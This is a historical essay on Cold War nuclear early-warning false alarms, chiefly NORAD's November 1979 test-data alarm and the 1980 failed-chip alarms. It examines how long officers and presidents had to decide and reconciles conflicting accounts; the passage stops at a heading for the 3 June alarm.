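# Nuclear early-warning false alarms and human judgment in minutes-long decision windows

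## How missile warning worked and how long people had to decide

A nuclear early-warning false alarm is a warning of missile attack when no attack is under way. The cause can be a failed electronic part, test data that reaches a live screen, or a real object that people or computers mistake for a weapon. Several times between 1979 and 1995, American or Russian warning systems gave false alarms. People had minutes to judge whether a nuclear war had begun, and nobody fired a missile in response.

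Leaders had little time to decide because the missiles were so fast. A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the central United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from waters near the coast can arrive in ten minutes or less. A government that wanted the option of striking back before the warheads landed had to detect the launch, work out what it meant, reach its leader and send an order in that time. Far more is public about how the United States did this than about how the Soviet Union did.

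### From sensor to command post

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated two false alarms from June 1980 for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, divides the American warning chain into sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication lines that process the data, and command posts where people decide what the data mean.

A warning normally starts when a satellite detects infrared light from a missile's motor, which in a large missile burns for some minutes after launch. *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress on how to protect a new ICBM, put the motor's short-wave infrared output at hundreds of kilowatts, enough for a satellite to detect from very far away. The system then compares the signal with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and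 on the Earth's surface give similar signatures, so a sensor sensitive enough to catch every missile will also report many things that are not missiles.

Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem, and it has remained one. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a partly declassified 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which now commands American nuclear forces. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero.

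The second kind of sensor is ground-based radar. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect ICBMs several minutes after the satellites did. A newer type of radar, PAVE PAWS, covered the approaches from the Atlantic and the Pacific, where submarines might fire, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. Radar tracks the object itself instead of the heat of its motor, so it can predict where a warhead will land. Radar also has its own sources of false alarms. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that in 1960 the BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack.

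Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor using different physics should confirm an attack, because a false signal in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Moonrise does not look like a rocket flame to a satellite, and whatever fools an infrared sensor is unlikely to return a radar echo on a missile's path. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas once called the chance of matching false alarms from two such systems infinitesimal, but the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental publisher of declassified records, notes beside their report that later analysts felt less certain. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account of the system in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that commanders would normally take no significant action on satellite data alone, unless that data was early and substantial.

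Dual phenomenology protects against errors that begin in a sensor, but much less against those that begin in the computer that combines the reports or the line that carries them, because these can occur while every sensor is working properly. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, electronic systems tend to make random errors, which seldom resemble a plausible attack, and have little ability to correct them. People correct errors well but can also make highly structured ones, such as loading the wrong tape into a computer so that a live system displays a simulated attack. The office judged the risk greatest where people and electronic systems interact, and held that nobody could set a limit on the probability of an error arising there.

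All the data went to NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that judged whether North America was under attack. Its computers under Cheyenne Mountain formed the 427M system. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the auditing office of Congress, called the communications segment the most critical part of 427M because every message in or out passed through it. One of the segment's two computers handled live data while the other ran as a backup.

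NORAD sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon; and the NMCC's alternate in Maryland (the ANMCC). Which data each post received directly mattered a great deal in the alarms of 1979 and 1980. The satellites and PAVE PAWS fed all four posts directly. For an SLBM attack, then, duty officers at SAC, the NMCC and the ANMCC had two separate displays, one computed from the sensors' own data and one from NORAD's processed version. If the two disagreed, the fault probably lay somewhere between the sensors and the displays. Data from every other sensor, including the BMEWS radars that would confirm an ICBM attack, went only to NORAD, so the other three posts had to rely on what NORAD sent them.

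NORAD also sent filler messages down the same lines all day so the other posts could check that the circuits worked. Until the summer of 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD could not see what those posts received.

### Three levels of emergency call

When the data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the four posts joined a formal conference. The lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, connected the duty officers. According to the 1985 Air Force account, the NMCC opened the conference while NORAD's command director was still questioning the sensor sites, and the director then told the others whether the launch threatened North America. The conference ended when NORAD's commander-in-chief made his judgment.

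These calls were part of the daily routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. They also counted conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, with 78 in 1979 (more than one a week) and 69 in the first half of 1980 (more than two a week).

All 3,703 routine conferences were called because a sensor had picked up some physical phenomenon or someone had changed a sensor's position or settings. Computers and communications equipment also produced false messages, but nobody kept records of these before June 1980. NORAD spokesmen thought they might occur two or three times a year. Crews therefore had constant practice with false indications from sensors but very little with those from computers and communications equipment.

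If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a Threat Assessment Conference. It brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could order the first measures to help forces survive. Hart and Goldwater listed four in 1979 and 1980:

- 3 October 1979: a radar on the Pacific coast picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.
- 9 November 1979: simulated attack data got into NORAD's computer system.
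- 15 March 1980: the Soviet Union fired four SLBMs in a training exercise, and one produced an unusual range of possible impact points.
- 3 June 1980: a chip in a communications computer failed.

GAO's list has a fifth, on 6 June 1980, when the same chip produced more false indications during a test.

The highest level, the Missile Attack Conference, would bring in the president. Nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported.

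### A budget of minutes

The time available in a real attack divides into detection, assessment, decision and execution. The Office of Technology Assessment worked out several illustrative schedules for a hypothetical future system with better equipment than the United States then had. The schedules therefore make the procedures of 1980 look better than they were, though the flight times apply to any system.

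| Stage | ICBM attack on missile silos | ICBM and SLBM attack that includes Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First impact | About minute 30 | Minute 5 to 10 |
| Detection | Satellites count the launches almost at once | The same |
| Assessment | Rough target area by minute 5, predicted impact points by minute 15 | Satellites and coastal radars show Washington as a target by about minute 5 |
| Decision | 5 to 10 minutes once the impact points are known | About 5 minutes at best, possibly none |
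| Execution | Order reaches the silos a few minutes before impact at the latest | An airborne command post sends the order after the capital is gone |

Experts disagree most about the execution stage. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed launch crews 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, plus four more for decoding and transmission. The research organisation RAND estimated in a 1975 study that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading critic of the posture, told the National Security Archive that the correct figure was three minutes at most, and that 11 minutes may have been a standard of the late 1960s.

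The choice of figure affects how long a president has to decide. If the missile's flight lasts 30 minutes and he will not decide before radar has predicted the impact points at minute 15, he then has 12 minutes on Blair's figure, eight on RAND's, and none on McDonnell Douglas's. Assessment may also run late, and someone has to find the president. In one of the illustrative schedules, he is not connected to the command posts until minute 10. Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff, later wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that the president had three to seven minutes to decide.

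The decision window is the time between a credible warning and the last moment at which a leader could order retaliation before the first warheads land. Its length depends heavily on what counts as credible. A president prepared to act on satellite data alone might have had up to 20 minutes, the Office of Technology Assessment's upper limit. Waiting for radar to confirm an ICBM attack guarded against false alarms but used up half or more of that time.

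SLBMs made the problem much worse because they could reach Washington before anyone had finished assessing an ICBM attack, and could destroy the radars and command posts needed for the assessment. In one version of the Office of Technology Assessment's schedule for an attack on the capital, the airborne command post loses contact with the president soon after minute 5 and no retaliatory launch takes place. In another, the president already has a two-way line open at that point, chooses a response, and dies a few minutes later. A mid-1981 Pentagon study put the time between the first SLBM breaking the surface and attacks on the command and communications network at 3.5 minutes. It found no combination of equipment and procedure fast enough to assess the attack, decide on a response and send the order in that time.

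Where flight times are very short, commanders may accept less certainty. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, theatre commanders want the fastest possible reports of regional missiles and accept more false ones as a result. The same instruction allows little room for error when the reported attack is on the United States. An SLBM fired close to the coast doesn't fit either standard well, because its flight time is as short as a regional missile's but a report of it requires the same judgment as a report of a strategic attack.

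### What officers could take back

Much of what happens in the first minutes of an alarm is reversible. A precautionary step is an action on warning that helps forces survive and that a later order can undo. Crews can run to their bombers and start the engines, an airborne command post can taxi or take off, and fighters can go up to look around. Even bombers that have left for their targets can be recalled, but an ICBM cannot be recalled after launch. This difference was already central to a study for the National Security Council in the years around 1960, whose writers thought it essential to avoid launching irrecoverable missiles on a false warning.

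Alerting the bombers required less proof than judging that an attack was under way, which required dual phenomenology. Under SAC's standing instruction before June 1980, the duty officer had to alert the bomber and tanker force on *any* indication of missile attack, without first comparing NORAD's version with the data straight from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater defended the early engine starts as prudent because the aircraft would have only a few minutes to escape. They pointed out that many more steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders, lay between starting the engines and a nuclear strike, and in their view the United States had come nowhere near unleashing nuclear war.

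GAO was less reassuring in congressional testimony in 1985, saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during these alarms. The two judgments are compatible if GAO meant reactions such as sending aircraft up, which is alarming but far short of a missile launch. Neither judgment settles another problem, which is that a step its own commander can cancel may still look to the other side like preparation for attack. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. An unnamed defence official declined to assure them that this would not happen, and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

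### Launch on warning

None of these time limits would bind a president who was willing to wait. Missile submarines at sea can survive a first strike and answer it later. The clock presses hardest under launch on warning, which means firing missiles on the evidence of sensors before enemy warheads land. (American documents often say launch under attack. Some writers separate the two terms, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined them identically during the Cold War.)

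Planners wanted the option to launch before incoming warheads arrived because they feared losing the missiles in their silos. By the early 1970s officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union to put several accurate warheads on each of its largest ICBMs, which might then destroy most of the American land-based force on the ground. If the American missiles had already been launched, the warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown, then a member of the American arms-control delegation and later secretary of defence, argued in 1970 that merely having this capability would make a Soviet attack risky and unattractive, although he conceded that false warnings kept it from being a sure tactic. Many supporters valued the option as a deterrent. They wanted Soviet planners to believe that the United States might launch, and hoped it would never face that decision.

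Launch on warning drew objections from the start. Early in the Nixon administration, a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, said that half of the initial reports from one type of over-the-horizon radar were false, and he expected the new warning satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. Paul Nitze, a hawkish Pentagon veteran, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but said that policy should not require him to.

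The option still went into the American nuclear war plan, in the version that took effect on 1 October 1979. That autumn William Odom, a military officer on the White House national security staff, wrote a memorandum asking for its removal. He objected first that the sensors were "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are under attack". He also complained that planners had given little thought to the targets, many of them Soviet silos that would be empty by then, and that the explosions from this first salvo could destroy American warheads arriving in a larger strike a few minutes later. The memorandum probably got no further than his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser.

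The false alarm of 9 November followed within weeks. The National Security Archive observes that the satellites and radars proved their worth that night by contradicting the false report. Odom was asking for more than that, since a working sensor can contradict a false alarm by detecting nothing. To justify firing, the sensors would have to show, in time to act, that an attack was coming and that the silos were its target, and no false alarm can test whether they could. Blair argued that adding launch under attack to the plan also weakened older safeguards, including the expectation that a president would wait for proof of an attack.

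Under a nuclear policy directive that Ronald Reagan issued after taking office in 1981, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it would deliberately keep Soviet planners uncertain about how it would respond.

Soviet policy is harder to establish. American intelligence reported during the Carter administration that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has maintained that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture.

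The United States still keeps the option of launching under attack but says it does not depend on it. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written in 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher explains that US forces are always ready to launch promptly, but no rule obliges the president to launch on a warning. The Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, since enough forces would survive a first strike. Dumbacher also describes a proposal for the president to decide during the attack but order the military to wait until a set time to carry out the decision. She thinks the proposal is unlikely to be adopted because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

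The Trump administration has not formally replaced the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no new review and considered the 2018 one sufficient. The Pentagon has instead carried out a less formal "nuclear strategy review", the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reported in August. Later that month, the Arms Control Association (2026) wrote that revised guidance for the use of nuclear weapons would follow, with more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed and that the aim was to widen the president's options and "decision space" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

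Russia told the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, in a national report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. That statement doesn't cover how soon people would have to decide, but the National Security Archive reads remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia plans to strike back on warning.

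### Time or understanding

Arguments for a longer decision window assume that an officer or a president would judge better with more time. That seems right for a false alarm, since waiting long enough would show that no warheads were landing. It is less clear for a real attack. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that sensor data from the first minutes might be the most complete information anyone would have for a long time, because the attack itself would wreck communications. Some doubts also have little to do with how much time is available. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel thought it possible that no president could be sure an attack was in progress until nuclear weapons had gone off.

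Hart and Goldwater found the same difficulty lower in the chain. They praised the controllers of June 1980 for recognising erroneous data, but asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack preceded by such data. A checklist helps under pressure when events match the pattern its writers expected. The senators doubted that anyone could write one for every pattern, and wondered whether training taught controllers the right balance between following checklists and using their own judgment.

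A person facing a warning may fail because time runs out, or because the display would make no sense however long they had. These failures call for different remedies, and the historical record allows at least a rough test to distinguish them. The test compares each alarm's resolution time, from the first false indication to an authoritative judgment that there is no attack, with the decision window that a real attack of that kind would have allowed. Where people reached the right answer with minutes to spare, it also matters what convinced them, and whether they would still have had that reason if the false picture had been more coherent.

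## November 1979: test data on NORAD's live displays

On the morning of 9 November 1979, the displays under Cheyenne Mountain showed the Soviet Union firing many missiles at North America. NORAD was testing software for its warning computers, and data from a simulated attack had entered the live system.

The most detailed account from the time is a Top Secret memo that Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, wrote for President Carter. Odom passed it to Brzezinski on 21 November, remarking that it added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the president, but that Carter should have the chance to read the longer version (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Brown wrote the memo before the Air Force had finished investigating, and he plainly wanted to reassure. But he also admitted several mistakes, which makes the memo more useful than that month's public statements.

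### From first alarm to "spurious"

The system was designed to forward warnings automatically, so the false one went from Colorado to command centres elsewhere in the United States and in Canada and Britain. The National Security Archive puts the apparent attack at 1,400 ballistic missiles, and Brown told Carter that the NORAD display showed more than 200 SLBMs on their way. The staff in Cheyenne Mountain could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. Meanwhile, the deputy director for operations at the NMCC called a Threat Assessment Conference.

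According to Brown, officials at SAC and the NMCC noticed in less than a minute that their screens showed things that could not have appeared during a real mass attack. At NORAD, inconsistencies began to emerge after about a minute. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the fact that officers at SAC and the NMCC could compare NORAD's information with data from the satellites themselves.

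Brown referred to many anomalies and described two. The infrared satellites and their data links were working normally and showed no launches. The radars that watched for SLBMs were also working normally and had detected nothing.

Knowing that the sensors were working mattered, because a blank screen can also mean a failed satellite or a broken line. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that the warning centre was in contact with the radar sites, which reported no attack. He points out that the alarm would have been much more serious if those communications had been down or the radars had happened to pick up an unrelated missile launch.

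The size of the displayed attack probably also helped the officers recognize it as false. Two hundred submarine missiles should have appeared on the coastal radars within minutes, so the lack of detections was strong evidence against the display. The northern radars detect ICBMs later, so a lack of detections there would have meant nothing in the first minute or two. If the scenario had contained only ICBMs, the officers would have had to rely at first on the satellites alone.

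Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the threat spurious. Its members saw no need for a Missile Attack Conference, so nobody brought in the president.

### Eight minutes, and a missing "no"

Two published summaries contradict each other on what NORAD decided. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared on the screens that an "attack was underway". NORAD took eight minutes to assess with confidence that *no* strategic attack was under way, according to a history page from the Air Force Historical Foundation.

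The documents support the Foundation's account. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent to brief NATO allies on 28 November, matches Brown's account that every command had identified the data as false in under six minutes. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart in December that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Hart later co-wrote the Senate report on the 1980 alarms. If NORAD had concluded at minute eight that an attack was in progress, the next step would have been a Missile Attack Conference. Hart and Goldwater reported that nobody had ever convened one.

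The headline and the history page share a number and nearly the same phrase. Probably both go back to one NORAD record, and the "no" fell out of the headline. (The Foundation's page has a slip of its own, since it dates the film *WarGames* to 1980 instead of 1983.)

That leaves a smaller difference, between six minutes and eight. Brown was timing the conference's evaluation, whereas the Foundation was timing NORAD's statement of confidence, a formal report it owed to the other posts. Both figures can be right, and they put the resolution time at six to eight minutes. The Foundation also reports that the test data ran for only three minutes, so people spent about half of the alarm or more working out what they had just seen.

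A verdict after six to eight minutes would have been soon enough in an ICBM attack, but in an SLBM attack on Washington, the conference would have used up all the time a president had to decide. The display showed hundreds of SLBMs. The officers' early doubts are therefore more impressive than their final verdict. Within a minute they had good evidence that the display was wrong, which came more from a second source of data than from studying the display itself.

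### What took off

Aircraft were taking off by the time the conference reached its conclusion. NORAD alerted its interceptor force and launched ten fighters. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct American forces during a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington. According to the National Security Archive, neither the president nor the secretary of defense was on board.

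Brown counted both launches among the things that had gone wrong, and told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures behind them. The State Department gave the allies a milder account. Its briefing points described a small number of air defence aircraft, without nuclear weapons, that their commanders recalled within a few minutes, but did not mention the launch of the president's command post.

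According to the same briefing, the fighters took off because of "an alert prior to that time". The National Security Archive, following the political scientist Scott Sagan, interprets this as a false claim that an earlier alert had sent them up. But the phrase comes just after the sentence about the six-minute finding, so it may mean only that the fighters took off before the commands reached that finding.

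Accounts differ more seriously about the nuclear forces. Brown told the president that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher state of alert for any American nuclear force. The State Department told the allies the same. Later writers describe something much more alarming:

- Wright has missile crews on heightened alert and bomber crews on their way to their planes.
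- The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group for which Wright was writing, has the missile crews on the highest alert and the bomber crews aboard, ready for take-off.
- Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, has both forces on full alert.

Brown's memo is the better evidence, even though he had an obvious interest in playing down the incident and the State Department was preparing allies for a contentious vote on new missiles. The memo was secret and written within two weeks of the event, and the White House could easily have checked its statement about bombers.

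Brown's account that the force was not activated is hard to reconcile with the standing instruction Hart and Goldwater described, to alert SAC's bombers on any indication of attack. That instruction was still in force on 9 November, and the duty officer had such an indication. Perhaps he held back because the satellite display was empty, or perhaps crews took some first step that Brown did not count as activating the force.

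Still, the most likely explanation for the later accounts is confusion with June 1980, when a failed chip sent out false missile counts. Bomber crews did run to their aircraft and start the engines that time, and *The New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert.

The Union of Concerned Scientists also writes that leaders "decided against retaliation" after the satellites failed to confirm the attack. In Brown's account, nobody with the authority to retaliate took part in the conference, so the participants could not have made that decision.

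### The tape that nobody could trace

Press reports that month, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a NORAD employee for loading a training tape into the wrong computer. Wright repeated this explanation in 2015, and UPI (2019) wrote that NORAD's systems had mistaken a launch drill for an attack.

The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was being used to test the 427M computers, and nobody could explain how its output passed into the regular warning display.

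NORAD set up an Operations Review Board to explain the incident. The board worked much like an aircraft accident investigation and spent four months on testing and analysis. Hartinger (1980), writing as NORAD's commander-in-chief to the Air Force chief of staff, reported the result on 14 March, after delaying the report so the board could run one last test on 14 February. None of the tests reproduced the precise failure of the device under suspicion, the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

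The tape story is therefore more unproven than refuted. A recording may well have played a part, since the State Department's own cable refers to a recorded test scenario, but nobody established that a person had put it in the wrong machine. This matters for the remedy, because more careful employees would prevent another alarm only if carelessness had caused the first. Brown's memo describes a different weakness, a connection between a test computer and the system that was watching for a real attack.

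Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and a warning to everyone concerned. He made this claim almost three months before the board's final failed attempt to reproduce the fault. Keeping the computers disconnected was sensible even without a diagnosis, because it would keep test data out of the main system. But "eliminated" was too strong, because the rule still allowed the connection under certain conditions.

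### Why NORAD was testing on the live system

Hart asked NORAD why it had allowed this kind of testing on the 427M. According to the National Security Archive, the officers replied that NORAD had recognised the problem beforehand and recommended an auxiliary computer on which programmers could test in isolation, but had been turned down for "lack of funds".

The testing also could not easily stop, because the 427M was still unfinished. GAO found that the system had been due to reach its first operational milestone in 1976 but was not expected to reach it until November 1981. By then it had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. NORAD's military and civilian staff were writing the software for two of its three main segments, including the one that received the simulated attack.

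Much of the work resulted from a 1970 directive from the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff that NORAD use the military's standard command-and-control computers. Those machines were not built to process data as it arrived, which missile warning requires, so programmers had to write more complicated software, all of which needed testing. The added complexity cost nearly $3 million a year, or almost a quarter of NORAD's spending on software. The subject was sensitive in the Air Force. In reporting on their session with Hart, the officers noted that they had avoided discussing the connection between the 427M and the standard command-and-control system.

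After the alarm, NORAD got the money for a separate test facility, which it built in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain, for $16 million. The facility was functionally equivalent to the 427M, so programmers could develop software there and test it under heavy loads without touching the live system. In his March letter, Hartinger had still listed the facility among the major outstanding actions. He wanted it partly so that work on the 427M could continue without disrupting operations.

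In May 1981, GAO reported that NORAD no longer tested on the live computers and that this type of false alert should not recur. It attributed the alarm to errors in operating procedure, a firmer diagnosis than Hartinger had been willing to give. The report also repeats the Air Force inspector general's finding that the 427M had run $80 million to $100 million over budget, much more than the cost of a separate place to test.

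### The call at three in the morning

The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm comes from Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski and told it in his 1996 memoir. The National Security Archive reprinted it in 2012. In this version, Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wakes him by telephone at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles are on their way. Brzezinski knows that the president will have only a few minutes to order retaliation. He asks Odom to confirm the launch, the targets, and that SAC is launching its planes. Odom calls back to report 2,200 missiles, an all-out attack. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, because he expects everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski means to telephone Carter, Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show no launches. Gates blames exercise tapes that someone had mistakenly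 put into the computer.

For years, writers took this as a description of the 9 November alarm. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* did so in November 2019, forty years later, and UPI changed the reported time of the alarm to 3 a.m. to match.

Gates's story of a call to Brzezinski in the middle of the night does not fit the November alert. The newspaper report reproduced in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) places the alert "yesterday morning". According to the same report, officials were sceptical of the warning and did not think it urgent enough to notify top government or military figures. In 2012 the National Security Archive tried to reconcile the two accounts by suggesting that officials had concealed the call from reporters, but that explanation is unnecessary if there was no such call in November.

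The early hours of 3 June 1980 fit much better. Hart and Goldwater put the start of that alarm at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written three days later, confirms that there was a threat assessment call early on 3 June. Odom was on the call, and the National Security Archive quotes his comment afterwards: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

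Other details support the same conclusion. Brzezinski's question about SAC's planes fits a night when their crews were starting the engines. The figure of 2,200 also suggests June 1980, when a faulty chip put 2s where there should have been zeros, whereas the November total was 1,400.

Odom had already dealt with a similar alarm on 3 October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski later that day that the NMCC had put him on a threat assessment call at 4 a.m. after a West Coast radar reported a missile. He added that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call, which would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown. Because a threat assessment call could reach Odom while Brzezinski slept, it is plausible that Brzezinski would first hear of an attack from his assistant. The October alarm also means that the two men had at least three alarms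 within eight months to keep apart in memory, two of them at night.

In March 2020, after the National Security Archive published newly declassified documents, Kimball corrected the essay that Inter Press Service had carried, changing the date of the call to 3 June 1980. But he still attributes that night's alarm to software simulating a Soviet attack, which was the cause in November. Gates's version also seems to mix the two alarms, combining the hour, numbers and bombers of June with the cause of November.

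June 1980 is therefore the more likely date, but the new documents do less to support the rest of the story. They show that there was a conference call and that Odom listened to it. The three telephone calls, and the claim that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president, still rest on what Brzezinski told Gates. So there is no good evidence that anyone in the White House had to weigh retaliation on the day of the November alarm.

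### Brezhnev's complaint and the American reply

The Soviet leadership complained within days. On 13 November, Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a message from Leonid Brezhnev for Carter. Some sources date the visit to 14 November, but Vance mentioned it in his report to Carter of the 13th, now among the documents of the National Security Archive.

Brezhnev called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be no errors in such matters. He was especially troubled by press reports that no responsible official, including the president and the secretary of defense, had heard about it at the time.

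American officials argued for three weeks about how to answer. In the memo *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message the start of a propaganda campaign, which he thought was meant to play on Carter's known feelings about nuclear weapons. This was plausible because NATO ministers were to decide on 12 December whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Soviet news agency TASS had already taken up Brezhnev's line. Odom wanted a sharp reply, and the Pentagon thought a draft by Gates was much too soft. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, saw no reason to send another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside that view.

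Shulman lost anyway because, according to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the harsher text by accident and then did not want to reopen the matter. An apparent draft, in another document from the National Security Archive, had described the press accounts as incomplete and therefore misleading, and seems to have included agreement with Brezhnev that such errors should not happen. The message that a mid-level State Department official handed to the Soviet embassy on 4 December contained no such concession. In it, the United States called Brezhnev's note "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets replied later that month that they had not raised the matter for the sake of polemics and that their concern was "profound and natural".

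Brezhnev was at least right that Carter and Brown were not told during the alarm. Hart asked NORAD about this in December. Brown took it as a sign that the system had worked, since the duty officers had dismissed the warning before it needed to go any higher. That is a fair defence when the warning is false. But if the warning had been real, a president who first heard of it when the conference ended would have lost six minutes, and if the missiles came from submarines, he might have had no time left.

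In a memo addressed to Vance, which may never have reached him, Shulman wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. He also thought the United States could hardly blame the Soviets for being anxious. It is still unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alarm before American newspapers wrote about it. Brezhnev's message refers only to "reports", and the National Security Archive leaves the question open.

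## May and June 1980: a failed chip and contradictory missile counts

Between 28 May and 6 June 1980, NORAD's equipment sent false warnings of a missile attack to other command posts three times. The displays showed contradictory numbers, and no sensor had detected a launch. Even so, SAC's bomber crews twice ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and the 3 June alarm lasted more than half an hour.

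Brown described all three alarms to Carter on 7 June in a Top Secret memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). He told the president that these alarms, unlike the one in November, came from a hardware or software failure rather than improper testing. They further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he considered the situation very serious.

### How a zero became a 2

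NORAD's main computers analysed the sensor data. A smaller machine, a communications multiplexer, then put the results into messages for SAC, the NMCC, the ANMCC and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa. It also produced the constant filler messages that tested the lines.

These line checks had the same format as a report of a real attack, including fields for the number of SLBMs and ICBMs launched. Those fields normally held zeros, but a failing chip in the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. According to Hart and Goldwater, it did this at random, so different posts received altered data at different times and the 2s appeared in different fields. The displays at the posts automatically showed the resulting numbers as missiles.

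The message for a working line therefore differed from a warning of mass attack by only a few digits. If the line check had used an ordinary test message, the broken chip would have garbled that message and nobody would have seen any missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon blamed "faulty message design" as well as the 46-cent chip. GAO also blamed insufficient software checking of NORAD's outgoing warning messages.

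NORAD's own screens received their data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, so they never showed the false missiles. NORAD had the most sensor data and was responsible for judging whether an attack was under way, but its staff could not see what had alarmed the other command posts. When another post telephoned, they could say that they had no sign of an attack, but they could not explain why the caller's screen showed missiles.

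Most of the false counts fit the official explanation because they contain only 2s and zeros: 2, 200, 220, 2,000 and 2,020. The exceptions are the 9,000 missiles shown on the ANMCC's display on 28 May and the six shown on the NMCC's on 6 June. In ordinary binary code, one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2, but turning a 0 into a 6 or a 9 takes two. The chip may have failed in more ways than the official account describes, or someone may have misreported those two counts.

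Investigators were fairly sure that they had found the faulty chip. All three alarms occurred while NORAD had its computers in the same configuration, and Brown told Carter that each one had been traced to the same component. Ford Aerospace, a contractor, worked with NORAD's engineers on the failures and identified the chip as a 74175. Four separate analyses ruled out the tarnish on its pins as a cause.

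But when Brown wrote to Carter again on 12 July, he reported that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive notes that this seems to conflict with the Senate report's account that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June, and suggests that later attempts failed. A chip that fails only intermittently could well produce both results.

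### Six seconds on 28 May

During the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. At nearly the same time, the ANMCC's display briefly showed its 9,000. The displays at NORAD and the NMCC showed nothing, according to *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper that a NORAD staff officer prepared that July (Budura, 1980). Nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

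Brown told Carter that there had been no reaction because staff had immediately recognised the display as an anomaly and because it had been too brief for anyone to start alert actions. The brevity probably mattered more. On 3 and 6 June, SAC took about two minutes to send its crews to their aircraft, even though its officers had good reason to doubt the warning.

### The 33 minutes of 3 June

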